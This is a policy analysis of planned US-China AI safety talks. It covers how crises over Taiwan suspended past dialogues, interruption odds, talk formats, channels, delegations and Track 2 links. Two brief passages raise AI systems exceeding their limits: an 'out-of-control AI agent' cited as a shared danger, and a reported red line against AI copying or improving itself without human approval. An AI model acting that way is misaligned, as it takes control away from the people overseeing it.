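Careful preparation can contain an argument about chips, but it cannot keep a crisis over Taiwan from ending the meetings. Chinese officials who are angry about export controls have a reason to attend AI talks, because they can complain there and ask for relief. Taiwan rarely comes up in technical talks, and the experts who attend have nothing to offer on it. A crisis usually starts with people who have no part in the talks. In August 2022, Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, traveled to Taipei, and the Biden administration had no power to forbid the trip. An arms sale can also set off a crisis. Beijing then calls off meetings on other subjects to show how seriously it takes Taiwan.

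### The suspensions of 2022 and 2024

Pelosi visited Taiwan on 2 and 3 August 2022. On 5 August Beijing announced eight countermeasures (*The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures*, 2022). Each gap below runs from that day to the first publicly known contact of the same kind.

| What Beijing stopped | First known contact afterwards | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Talks between theater commanders, who lead each side's forces in the region (canceled) | Phone call, September 2024 | 25 months |
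| Defense Policy Coordination Talks between the two defense ministries (canceled) | January 2024 | 17 months |
| Meetings on preventing accidents between ships and aircraft (canceled) | April 2024 | 20 months |
| Repatriation of illegal immigrants (suspended) | Large deportation flight, mid-2024 | Nearly 23 months |
| Legal assistance in criminal cases (suspended) | No clear public date | Unknown |
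| Work against transnational crime (suspended) | No clear public date | Unknown |
| Counternarcotics (suspended) | Working group, January 2024 | Nearly 18 months |
| Climate talks (suspended) | Envoys' talks, November 2022 | 3 months |

None of the three military contacts that Beijing "canceled" resumed for at least 17 months, although the word suggests that it was only calling off the next meeting. China Aerospace Studies Institute's *ITOW* (2022), a US Air Force translation of the Chinese text, even describes the first item as a phone call.

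Climate talks formally resumed quickly, after Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Bali. But when John Kerry, the US climate envoy, went to Beijing in July 2023, Hong Kong Free Press' *Tackling climate crisis requires new definition of China-US cooperation* (2023) still described the two countries as reviving stalled diplomacy. In practice, the break in talks lasted closer to a year.

When Beijing announced which talks it was calling off, it left out trade, finance and science. Three weeks later, on 26 August, American and Chinese regulators signed an agreement that let US inspectors examine the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York. Technical work on a sensitive subject went ahead during the crisis, but Beijing had a strong reason to allow it, because American law would otherwise have forced those companies off US exchanges. Military contact did not stop completely either. The two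 defense ministers met in Cambodia that November.

The 2024 suspension was much narrower. American and Chinese officials had discussed nuclear arms control in Washington in November 2023, for the first time in five years, according to VOA, the US government broadcaster. On 17 July 2024, a Chinese spokesman announced that Beijing would "hold off" on a second round because of American arms sales to Taiwan. For talks to resume, Washington had to respect China's "core interests" and create "necessary conditions" for dialogue, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2024* (2024). Neither term is specific enough for an American official to know when the US has met it. The second round had not taken place when Biden left office six months later.

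Other contacts continued. In August 2024 the two governments agreed in principle to a second round on AI, and in September the theater commanders finally had their call. Biden and Xi made their statement on human control of nuclear weapons in November, while the nuclear arms talks were still suspended.

Arms sales probably do not fully explain the decision. *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang 2024) lists four sales that Washington had announced since the November meeting, together worth a little over $1 billion, and $2 billion in military financing that Congress had approved. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced an $11 billion package, the largest ever. Beijing reacted angrily, but Xi still received Donald Trump five months later.

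For weeks before the July announcement, American officials had also been complaining that China was avoiding a second round. Kimmel, the former diplomat who surveyed negotiators, believes that Beijing would rather catch up with the United States in nuclear weapons than negotiate from behind. If so, Beijing lost little by giving up the arms control talks, and it could cite Taiwan as a respectable reason. AI talks would be more likely to survive a crisis if Beijing wanted something from them, as it did from the audit agreement.

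### Belgrade and the EP-3

Two earlier breaks also began with a sudden crisis outside the talks, though neither involved Taiwan. In May 1999, during NATO's war over Kosovo, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. Washington called the bombing a mistake, but Beijing did not accept that explanation. China suspended military exchanges and talks on arms control and human rights. Negotiations on its entry into the World Trade Organization also stopped, but they resumed in September, after the two presidents met. Military talks resumed after about eight months and arms control talks after about fourteen.

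On 1 April 2001 a US Navy EP-3 surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 American crew members for 11 days. This time Washington was responsible for much of the reduction in contact. Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary, restricted military contacts, and the annual defense talks were not held again until December 2002, 20 months after the collision. But officers from both sides held a special meeting on air and sea safety in September 2001, and China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001.

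In all these cases, trade continued or recovered within months, while regular military talks took much longer to resume. The EP-3 case also shows that a promise to protect AI talks would have to bind Washington as well as Beijing.

### The oasis and the desert

Beijing has long objected to the idea that one subject can be kept apart from the rest of the relationship. Its best-known statement of that objection came in September 2021, when Foreign Minister Wang Yi spoke by video to Kerry, who was in Tianjin for climate negotiations. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Wang Yi Meets with U.S. Special Presidential Envoy for Climate John Kerry* (2021), Wang said that the Americans wanted climate cooperation to be an "oasis", but warned that if deserts surrounded it, it would sooner or later turn to desert too.

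Wang also complained of "one-way traffic", which suggests Beijing's reasoning. Keeping technical talks separate from other disputes lets Washington choose the subjects on which it gets China's help while putting pressure on China everywhere else. Withholding that help is one of the few ways Beijing can retaliate against that pressure. Beijing also has a domestic reason, since an official who holds a friendly technical meeting during a crisis over Taiwan may look weak.

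*U.S. climate envoy Kerry urges China to keep politics out* (Stanway, 2021) reported Kerry's answer that climate was "not ideological, not partisan, and not a geostrategic weapon". Separating climate from other disputes was Kerry's first condition for cooperation, according to Asia Society, and a Chinese spokesman had dismissed the idea early on. But in Beijing's account of the call, Kerry also said that climate cooperation could create opportunities to address the wider difficulties. That makes separation harder to defend, because it implies that climate and the wider relationship affect each other.

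DW's *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales* (2024) reports that the Biden administration also tried to keep nuclear arms talks separate from other disputes, an approach it called "compartmentalization". When Beijing suspended the talks, a State Department spokesman said that tying them to arms sales "undermines strategic stability". The American argument is persuasive for AI, because an engineered pathogen or an out-of-control AI agent would be no less dangerous during a crisis over Taiwan, and two governments that already expected the worst might mistake an accident for an attack.

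Beijing may not find this convincing. In 2022 it canceled meetings meant to prevent accidents at sea and in the air, just as such accidents were becoming more likely. Chinese officers have argued that such safety rules make it easier for American forces to operate close to China, so Beijing sees some benefit in leaving the danger in place. It would be harder to argue that China benefits from the danger of a terrorist with a biological weapon, which is one more reason to start with biological misuse.

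The climate talks offer some evidence for both views. Two months after the oasis remark, the United States and China issued a joint climate declaration in Glasgow, although relations were still poor. Nine months after that, Wang's ministry suspended the talks, as he had warned could happen. Technical talks kept separate from the wider relationship seem able to survive a long period of hostility but not necessarily a sudden shock.

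### Taiwan at the summits of 2026

Xi raised Taiwan with Trump at each of their three meetings this year. In Beijing in May he called it "the most important issue" between the two countries and warned of "clashes and even conflicts" if they handled it badly, according to a Chinese spokeswoman's post quoted in Fortune's *Trump tells Xi it's an honor to be your friend* (2026). The White House left Taiwan out of its own statement, as Outlook India's *At Trump-Xi Summit, China Draws Red Line, Warns Of 'Conflicts' Over Taiwan* noted.

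Unnamed sources told the Japanese news agency Kyodo that China intended to cancel the September summit if Washington approved new arms sales first (The Straits Times, *China threatens to cancel summit if US approves new arms sales*, 2026). Washington approved none, so nobody knows whether Beijing would have carried out the threat. The two presidents announced the AI dialogue at the summit, so canceling it would have removed the occasion for that announcement.

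At the White House, Xi asked Trump to handle Taiwan with caution "so as to lay a solid foundation" for cooperation, according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026). Wang had made much the same argument to Kerry five years earlier. Xi also urged the United States to oppose Taiwanese independence. In Shenzhen in November, Trump said only that Washington does not support it, which is weaker. Xinhua's account of that meeting, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), places Xi's warning about Taiwan immediately after his call to keep AI under human control.

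Trump has also linked Taiwan to other business, saying in May that arms sales could be "a very good negotiating chip" with Beijing. It would be awkward for an American delegation to insist that Taiwan has nothing to do with AI while Trump treats the island's defenses as something to bargain with. The next test may be a proposed $14 billion package of missiles, air defenses and anti-drone weapons. ABC News' *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan* (2026) reports that Congress approved the package in January but that it still needs Trump's final approval.

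### How likely an interruption is

A rough calculation can help decide how long a technical program should be. If suspensions occur at random, at an average rate of r a year, the probability that a program lasting T years runs without one is e^(−rT), where e is about 2.718. At an average of one suspension every four years (r = 0.25), a one-year program has a 78 percent chance of running without interruption, and a three-year program has a 47 percent chance.

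The figure of 0.25 is the two suspensions over Taiwan, in 2022 and 2024, divided by the eight years from 2019 to 2026. Other choices are just as defensible. For example, a longer period could include China's suspensions of military exchanges over arms sales to Taiwan in 2008 and 2010.

| Breaks counted | r | No interruption in one year | No interruption in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999, 2001, 2022 and 2024, over 28 years | 0.14 | 87% | 65% |
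| The same four plus 2008 and 2010, over 28 years | 0.21 | 81% | 53% |
| 2022 and 2024, over eight years | 0.25 | 78% | 47% |
| 2022 and 2024, over five years | 0.40 | 67% | 30% |

The last row is probably too pessimistic, because its period starts in the year of a suspension. All the rows may overstate the risk to AI talks, since Beijing chooses which talks to suspend and did not suspend those on AI in 2024. But at any of these rates, a three-year joint project would have a serious chance of losing contact partway through.

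The length of a break matters as much as its frequency. If talks run for four years on average and then stop for 18 months, as many did after 2022, they are suspended 27 percent of the time in the long run. If each break lasts only three months, the share falls to 6 percent.

The formula also wrongly assumes that a crisis is equally likely in every month, when governments choose the timing of arms sale announcements. *U.S. may delay Taiwan arms sale amid more Trump-Xi meetings* (Focus Taiwan, 2026) cites analysts who said in September that Washington might hold back the pending package because the two presidents were due to meet twice more this year. The second meeting is in Miami in mid-December. Unless they plan another soon afterwards, one reason for delay will then disappear, so the risk could be higher in early 2027 than it was this autumn. Tension is also likely around Taiwan's next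 presidential election, in January 2028. Crises can also come close together, because a government that is already angry has less patience with the next offense.

### Protecting the work

The simplest precaution is to divide the work into short packages. At the same rate of 0.25 a year, a six-month package has an 88 percent chance of finishing without interruption. If three years of work are divided into six such packages, a suspension would interrupt at most six months of unfinished work. The division does not make a crisis less likely, and the chance of completing all six packages without interruption is still 47 percent. Each package should end with something that both countries can use alone, such as a list of agreed definitions or a written procedure for reporting a test. However, some subjects need years of work, and short deadlines may push officials toward the easy ones.

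The choice of host can lower the risk. Military hosts have a poor record, but civilian hosts are not always safe either, since five of the eight items on the 2022 list were civilian. Trade and finance officials have the best record, and they already handle the AI talks. Global Times reported that China's commerce ministry promised to stay in close communication on follow-up work through the trade consultations. On the American side, Bessent was still speaking for the talks in November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he described plans to share testing methods and set up a direct line for alerts about serious incidents.

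If hosting the AI talks within the trade talks halved the rate of interruption to 0.125 a year, a three-year program would have a 69 percent chance of avoiding interruption. But Chinese officials are most likely to raise chips in the trade talks. Moving the AI talks to another ministry might reduce that problem but leave them more exposed to a crisis over Taiwan. As a possible compromise, Bessent and He Lifeng could remain the political sponsors while technical officials meet separately, on dates unrelated to tariffs.

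Experts who know each other can continue some work when officials stop meeting. During the 2022 suspension, Kerry and his Chinese counterpart, Xie Zhenhua, stayed in informal contact, which probably helped them restart talks quickly after Bali. The unofficial AI dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua outlasted both suspensions. But Chinese scholars need official permission for many meetings, and nobody in an unofficial group can speak for a government. Unofficial contacts are most useful if officials have agreed beforehand which papers the experts may keep discussing.

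The two governments could promise now to keep the incident channel open even if one of them suspends the dialogue. They have already kept the channel separate from the planned military memorandum on crisis communication, so if civilians run it, it could stay open when military contacts break off.

A written promise to answer would give a Chinese official a reason to pick up the phone without waiting for new instructions. It would not force anyone to answer, and the Chinese military declined a call from the US defense secretary during the 2023 balloon incident. But Beijing has less to gain from ignoring an alert than from canceling a meeting, because canceling is a public protest, whereas ignoring an alert could leave China unprepared for an attack or a dangerous model.

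The promise could go into the action plan for the wider relationship that Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen to draw up. The plan could also say that if either side suspends the AI dialogue, resuming it goes on the agenda of the next leaders' meeting. Presidents restarted the trade talks in 1999, the climate talks in 2022 and most of the military talks in 2023, so this clause would formalize what has usually happened. It might also shorten the suspension if the leaders keep meeting often.

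## Choosing the kind of talks, the channel and the delegations

Before setting an agenda, governments choose what kind of talks to hold, which part of each government runs them, and who attends. These choices partly determine how exposed the AI talks are to disputes over chips and Taiwan. Each choice limits the next. For example, scientific agencies could run an exchange of testing methods, but they could not negotiate limits on what companies and armed forces may build. The ministry that runs the talks will also mostly send its own people.

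In 2026 the two governments worked in roughly the reverse order. Bessent and He Lifeng were already meeting about trade, so they took on AI as well. According to Quartz (2026), the other participants and the agenda were still undecided when Reuters reported in July that Bessent would lead the American delegation. Officials preparing the next exchange can still decide what kind of talks they want.

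### Four kinds of talks

MacCarthy and Schonander make the most modest proposal. They want technical specialists from government agencies to meet regularly and share information, plans and research, without either side making concessions in return. The talks would first cover hacking, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and failures such as defective code that could damage critical infrastructure. They expect some mutual understandings but no formal commitments. They think the nuclear statement of 2024 already worked this way, because negotiators bargained over when and how to announce it, but neither country's policy depended on the other's.

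Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls his version "AI safety in parallel", a phrase that MacCarthy and Schonander borrow for their own. The two proposals are similar, but Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, puts more weight on the domestic decisions each country makes for its own security, which he expects to matter most. Talks would improve those decisions and show each government what the other is doing. Otherwise, leaders on both sides are likely to assume that their rival is neglecting safety to win the race. Sheehan would share a technique even with an adversary if it made models 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. Nobody can measure safety that precisely, so specialists would have to debate each technique separately.

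An exchange of practices needs a short list of risks, regular dates and rules on what the specialists may disclose. Parallel action also needs each government to have safeguards that it can describe, which may be harder for Washington than for Beijing. China requires companies to register and test many of their models, and it publishes much of the technical guidance. The American system is voluntary and partly secret. An executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release, and security agencies then measure the models' hacking abilities against a classified benchmark. The administration also reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the model-testing institute in the Commerce Department, to stop publishing its evaluations while agencies carried out the order, according to Asia Society. An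 American delegate might therefore be unable to explain how the United States tests for dangerous hacking unless someone in Washington had approved a description in advance.

Paul Triolo, the industry analyst who warned about pairing safety talks with tighter controls, has proposed a "crisis management mechanism" in which the two governments would define red lines on AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, military escalation by autonomous systems, model theft, and use by non-state actors. MacCarthy and Schonander wrote in July that this was more than anyone could reasonably hope for in the next phase. But by late September the presidents had agreed to set up one part of such a mechanism, a channel for serious incidents.

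Red lines are much harder to agree on. The two governments would need a threshold, a way to tell when someone had crossed it, and some idea of the consequences. Talks on cyber operations and military escalation would involve intelligence agencies and armed forces, and would raise the dispute over Taiwan. Model theft is mainly an American complaint about Chinese companies. Before a first session on red lines, each delegation would need clearance from agencies that rarely discuss their work with outsiders.

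Agreements that constrain both countries are the most ambitious kind. MacCarthy and Schonander present McGuire as wanting the dialogue to aim for them, but in his own article they are a distant goal. He considers an effective agreement unattainable while China thinks it can catch up, and he advises Trump to create the conditions for one. McGuire puts the American lead at eight months and thinks much tighter export controls could extend it to 18 or 24 months. Beijing might then accept limits on its own models in return for modest limits on American ones. Most of the preparation in this plan therefore happens outside the talks. The two governments would still need a way to check compliance, and Washington would need support in Congress.

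The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, would avoid such agreements. Its *AI Dialogue with China* cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleships. Japan announced its withdrawal in 1934, after the other signatories had spent years planning their fleets around the limits. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built a huge weapons program. Both cases involve binding treaties that were hard to check or easy to abandon. Neither is a reason to avoid exchanging information, which the institute supports.

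| Kind of talks | Does each side's action depend on the other's? | What officials have to prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange of practices (MacCarthy and Schonander) | No | A short list of risks, regular dates for specialists, and rules on disclosure |
| Parallel action (Sheehan) | No | The same, plus a description of domestic safeguards that delegates may share |
| Crisis mechanism with red lines (Triolo) | Partly | Thresholds, people on duty, and clearance from military and intelligence agencies |
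| Limits on both countries (McGuire's long-term aim) | Yes | A way to check compliance, approval at home and, in McGuire's view, a longer American lead |

The September announcements combine an exchange with one part of a crisis mechanism. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said in his speech of 10 November that he wanted to share testing methods and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The second aim is close to Sheehan's purpose. Cai Cuihong, the Fudan scholar who favors mutual exchange, would limit it to high-risk issues. In *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, she warns against using AI security as a reason to restrict open-source models, scientific contacts or the movement of researchers.

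An exchange with some parallel action is therefore the most realistic choice for the next meeting. The incident channel needs separate preparation because it involves a small negotiation. Neither government is likely to keep reporting its own accidents if the other never does.

### Talks as a way to stall

One objection to all four kinds of talks is that a government could use them to gain time, or to look responsible while changing nothing. McGuire, who makes the most detailed case against Beijing, argues that it sees safety dialogues as a way to get the technology it needs, and cites the complaints about chips in Geneva. He adds that leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" through which great powers protect their advantages, and believe that concessions to Washington hastened the Soviet Union's decline. Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator, told Semafor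 that talks would probably involve the theft of intellectual property.

Washington could also stall. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. His administration could point to a dialogue with China whenever critics asked what it was doing about the dangers of AI. Asia Times reported that Chinese commentators expect more American controls whatever happens in the talks. Each government can tell its public that the other isn't serious about them.

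Stalling can do more harm in negotiations on mutual limits than in an exchange of practices. If the United States paused training a new model during negotiations on limits, China could use the time to catch up. In an exchange of practices, neither side has to hold anything back while it waits for an agreement. The Commerce Department tightened its chip rules three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, and Chinese companies kept building models throughout. A delegation that came with nothing to contribute would waste a scarce meeting and some experts' time, but it would not put the other side further behind.

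Some former American officials think talks are worthwhile even then, because of what Washington would learn. This answers the objection from an American point of view. But one of them, Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, spoke of understanding China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them, according to Chow. A Chinese official who read that would have a good reason to send delegates who knew very little.

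Sheehan replies that Americans should not simply believe Chinese officials who say they take a risk "very seriously", but that a technical conversation often shows whether the other side has really thought about a problem. This works only if each delegation includes someone who can tell a good answer from a rehearsed one. A poor answer can also be honest. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* recalled asking people involved in Chinese policy in September 2025 about safety risks, and being told that the subject was on the agenda but that they did not yet know what they thought about it.

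It is harder to stop a government from holding talks just to look responsible, because a photograph of two ministers shaking hands is useful even if nobody learns anything. One protection is for each side to agree to hand over a short paper before the meeting, such as two pages on how it tests models for one particular risk. Each government should also decide privately, before the first session, what would make it end the talks. Sheehan would walk away if Chinese officials were interested only in relief from chip controls. Another reasonable rule would be to move the work to unofficial experts if the other side failed to produce its paper for two meetings in a row. A government that sets such a rule early is less likely to keep meeting out of habit or to leave in anger after one bad session.

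### Foreign ministries, trade officials, technical agencies and the UN

An exchange of practices needs specialists more than ministers, but someone must have the authority to send the specialists and act on what they learn. Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where the people who know most about testing models have little power and the people with power lack specialists of their own. No available channel is equally strong in expertise and authority.

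| Channel | Political authority | Expertise on AI models | Exposure to other disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign ministries | Moderate | Low unless other ministries attend | High for Taiwan, moderate for chips |
| Treasury-led trade talks | High | Low | High for chips, lower for Taiwan |
| Technical agencies | Low | High | Moderate for chips, lower for Taiwan |
| UN venues | Low for this purpose | Mixed | High for the dispute over global rules |

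Foreign ministries are the usual choice to lead a delegation, and they know how to prepare a meeting. China's Foreign Ministry, however, lacks the rank, budget and technical staff to direct the agencies that manage AI, according to Asia Society. It can still bring those agencies to talks, as it did in May 2025, when Sun Xiaobo, the head of its arms control department, co-chaired an AI dialogue in Beijing with a British Foreign Office director. Officials from China's planning, science and industry ministries and its internet regulator attended, as did officials from the British technology department and Cabinet Office, according to the ministry's *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

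This is a decent model for an exchange, though Britain is not China's main rival in AI. Sun's department now coordinates AI policy within the ministry, so it would probably run a dialogue with Washington too. But Sun led the Chinese side in the nuclear talks that Beijing suspended over Taiwan in 2024. The State Department post that helped run the Geneva talks ended with the change of administration.

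Talks between technical agencies would be the most useful. CAISI has more expertise in testing frontier models than any other part of the US government, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI all let it evaluate their models. But it cannot block a release or speak for the United States, and its position is insecure. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new director after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. The Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks since 2024, but in a top-secret setting.

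China has no exact equivalent of CAISI. The body most like it, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of existing institutions and does not test models itself. One member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has been on an American export blacklist since 2025, which would make it awkward to include in talks. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, does run mandatory tests. Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, considers it the best counterpart on testing and standards, perhaps leading a working group. He doubts that it would lead a delegation, because it is mostly a domestic organization and built its tests to control political content.

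UN venues suit Beijing's principles better than Washington's, but Beijing evidently sees no need to choose between the UN and bilateral talks. On 28 September a reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry whether the bilateral dialogue meant that China was moving towards the American approach. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that the UN should remain the "main channel", but that China would also keep up its exchanges with the United States, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026).

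Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where all 193 UN members met in Geneva over the summer with a first report from an international scientific panel. Such a report could give American and Chinese experts a shared text to start from. But a meeting of 193 governments is unsuitable for comparing safeguards against biological weapons, and the Trump administration rejects global governance of AI. The UN is therefore more useful for bringing experts to the same city than for hosting the talks.

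### What the trade talks gain and lose

The Treasury-led channel is the only one that has produced results this year. The presidents approved the incident channel four days after the United States proposed it in the New York trade talks. CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026) had described the New York session as preparing for possible agreements at the summit. A proposal from a technical agency would have taken months to win the presidents' approval, if it won it at all.

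He Lifeng is also closer to AI policy than his title of trade negotiator suggests. He used to run the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, and a protégé of his runs it now. Sheehan reports that China's leaders put the NDRC in charge of coordinating AI policy across ministries after ChatGPT appeared, although they never announced this and nobody outside knows how well it works. Bessent has less to draw on, because the Treasury has traditionally had little to do with AI, and Asia Society expects his small staff to struggle to coordinate all the agencies that want to take part.

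This access comes with weaker separation from export controls. Two officials who handle tariffs, chips and AI in the same week can trade one for another even if the agenda doesn't link them. If a deal on the truce needs one more concession, a promise about AI testing might be the easiest thing to offer or withhold. Because the AI and trade talks share a calendar, AI sessions also tend to fall just before summits and truce deadlines, when both governments are adding up what they have won. The R Street Institute fears that finance ministries will produce commitments and metrics that look good as summit results but make little technical sense.

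There is some evidence against these fears. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said nobody discussed chip export controls at the Beijing summit in May, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. The September announcements contained no technical metrics either. But Greer had an obvious reason to deny that the controls were up for discussion, and one summit where they did not come up is weak evidence of what will happen in January, when the trade truce expires.

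Trade officials' access to leaders is worth the added risk when an item needs a leader's approval, as the incident channel did and a new promise about military AI would. A comparison of testing methods doesn't need that approval, so involving trade officials adds risk and little else. If Bessent and He Lifeng stay on as political sponsors while a technical group meets separately, the group will need its own mandate. The mandate should say that the group will send its reports to the sponsors but will not discuss chips or wait for progress on them, even in weeks when the sponsors are negotiating over chips.

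Regular dates would help keep such a group separate from the summits. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing dialogue modeled partly on the US–China military talks on safety at sea. They argue that the two countries can sustain dialogues about shared risks if meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both see some practical value. Even regular talks can be interrupted, as when Beijing canceled those military meetings in 2022. It eventually resumed them, so a standing arrangement may at least give officials a forum to return to.

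### Matching rank, expertise and instructions

Many Americans blame Geneva's poor results on mismatched delegations. MacCarthy and Schonander say that the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and McGuire largely agrees. But officials from China's technical ministries and the CAC also attended. Asia Society thinks the necessary expertise was "sorely lacking" and does not exempt the Americans.

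The mismatch probably had more to do with who led and what they had come to do. If so, exchanging lists of ministries would not have revealed it, because the Chinese list would have looked perfectly suitable. The two governments also need to tell each other what their delegates may say and decide. They could do this in four steps during the two months before a meeting:

1. Each government names its head of delegation and says what that person can approve without asking the capital.
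2. Each lists its other members by job and assigns at least one to every agenda item.
3. Each sends a one-page summary of its instructions: what the delegation may discuss, what it may agree provisionally, and what it will refer to another channel.
4. Each reports any change by a fixed date, so that the other can adjust its own list or postpone an item.

The summary need not reveal how far a government is willing to go. Before the Geneva talks, it would have helped to know a month ahead that the Chinese side meant to raise chips and the American side would refuse to discuss them. If the Chinese list of delegates for an item on testing named only diplomats, the Americans could ask for someone from the CAC's standards committee or save the item for another meeting.

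Most of the Chinese column below follows Sheehan, who has matched Chinese agencies to possible topics. The American column and both entries on biological misuse are judgments that draw on Asia Society's description of the agencies.

| Topic | Chinese counterpart | American counterpart | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and standards for frontier models | CAC and its standards committee | CAISI | The CAC can order tests, whereas CAISI depends on volunteers. |
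| Biological misuse | Science ministry and health agencies | CAISI and health agencies | Nobody clearly owns the subject in either government. |
| AI policy as a whole | NDRC | White House science office | The NDRC also plans China's computing power, so chips are close by. |
| Long-term direction of the technology | Science ministry | White House science office | The Chinese ministry advises leaders but has little part in regulation. |
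| International rules | Foreign Ministry | State Department | The governments disagree about the UN's role. |

The next problem is how senior the delegates should be. In July MacCarthy and Schonander mentioned a rumor that China might send Cai Qi, one of the seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee, which rules the country. Cai is Xi's chief of staff and, according to Sheehan, chairs the Party commission above the CAC. He also sits on the commission for national security. Few people in China could do more to make the regulator and the security agencies cooperate, and he could speak to Xi directly. But MacCarthy and Schonander worried that he would make a technical exchange political. Triolo thought Cai's authority would help only if both sides also brought experts in AI, cyber operations and intelligence.

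Washington would also find it hard to match Cai's rank. A cabinet secretary ranks below him, so Washington might feel obliged to send the vice president, and officials that senior could meet only rarely and would want something to announce. He Lifeng came to New York in September instead of Cai, but neither government has named a head of delegation for the next exchange, so Cai could still lead it, as rumored. For an exchange of practices, he would be more useful reading the results than attending. The CAC already reports to the commission he chairs, so a working group under the CAC could get its findings to him without the protocol his attendance would require.

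Beijing has a similar problem working out who speaks for Washington. Bessent has led so far, but the national cyber director's office and the National Security Agency have both sought a large role in overseeing frontier models. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that in October Trump put Clayton in charge of a new AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force". Clayton might gain a good deal of influence over American policy, but Chinese engineers would be unlikely to speak freely to the head of US intelligence. If he has a say in the talks, it would be better for him to help write the delegation's instructions than to join the delegation.

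### What AI companies want

Much of the knowledge that delegates need is held by small teams at the leading developers, who know best how their models behave. Asia Society argues that any agreement will need a way to draw on these teams. The companies also have a lot to gain or lose. Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access to their products in China and say that protecting the American lead is a matter of national security, but both have called for cooperation with China on safety, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

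In a September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Washington should slow China's progress, partly by keeping its chip restrictions, and that pacing AI development worldwide would require Chinese cooperation. Anthropic may sincerely believe both, but the chip restrictions also hold back its competitors. China's Foreign Ministry responded by condemning "fearmongering", and Global Times called the proposals a "Cold War playbook". Anthropic had already refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos. An Anthropic employee might therefore be the easiest member of the American delegation for the Chinese side to attack, even if that employee knew more than anyone else at the talks.

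Chinese developers want advanced chips, and many have built their business on open models, so they would presumably advise their government against limits on publishing such models. Companies on both sides might also hope to learn how a rival tests its models or to steer governments towards standards the companies already meet.

Companies can contribute without joining a delegation. Officials could put the same written questions to several developers, which makes it easier to notice when an answer mainly serves the company that gave it. A company engineer could then attend for a single technical item, as an adviser who has declared the employer's interests and has no say in what the government agrees to.

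### How unofficial experts reach officials

The other source of expertise is Track 2, which includes the dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua on AI and national security. R. David Edelman, a former White House official, spent seven years in a dialogue on the same subject. He discussed that experience in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), including the shared worry about AI-enabled cyber and biological risks. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together prominent scientists, issued statements from meetings at Ditchley Park in Britain in 2023 and in Beijing and Venice in 2024. The Beijing statement proposed red lines, among them that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

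Participants can carry ideas from these meetings to governments. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) describes participants with close government ties. China's Foreign Ministry relies on outside experts for technical advice, including a Tsinghua institute whose honorary dean, Fu Ying, is a former vice minister. Andrew Yao, a computer scientist who signed statements of the International Dialogues, also helped set up the China AI Safety and Development Association. The connection looks weaker on the American side. Asia Society says US officials, including those at CAISI, have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community.

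Track II dialogues can also produce written texts. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations runs a dialogue on the digital economy with a Chinese partner, and its eighth meeting, in October 2025, produced the *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). Former officials and people from industry discussed semiconductors there, among other subjects. A group like this lets experts argue about chips without taking up time in a safety meeting.

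It is much harder to show that any of this changed an official agenda. The best candidate is the Brookings–Tsinghua work on AI risks from non-state actors. The project had already published a report when Bessent announced in May that he wanted to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. But Anthropic had revealed in April what Mythos could do, which would have worried a Treasury secretary even without the report. Bessent has not publicly credited the report.

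The timing of other meetings is also evidence against a large effect. The experts in Thailand met at about the same time as the officials in Geneva in 2024, too late to influence that agenda. An American group visited Shanghai and Beijing for six days in April 2026 to see whether there was a basis for dialogue. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing*, the Wall Street Journal reported while the group was still in China that AI would be on the summit agenda. The visit did not put AI on the agenda, though it may have improved some briefing papers.

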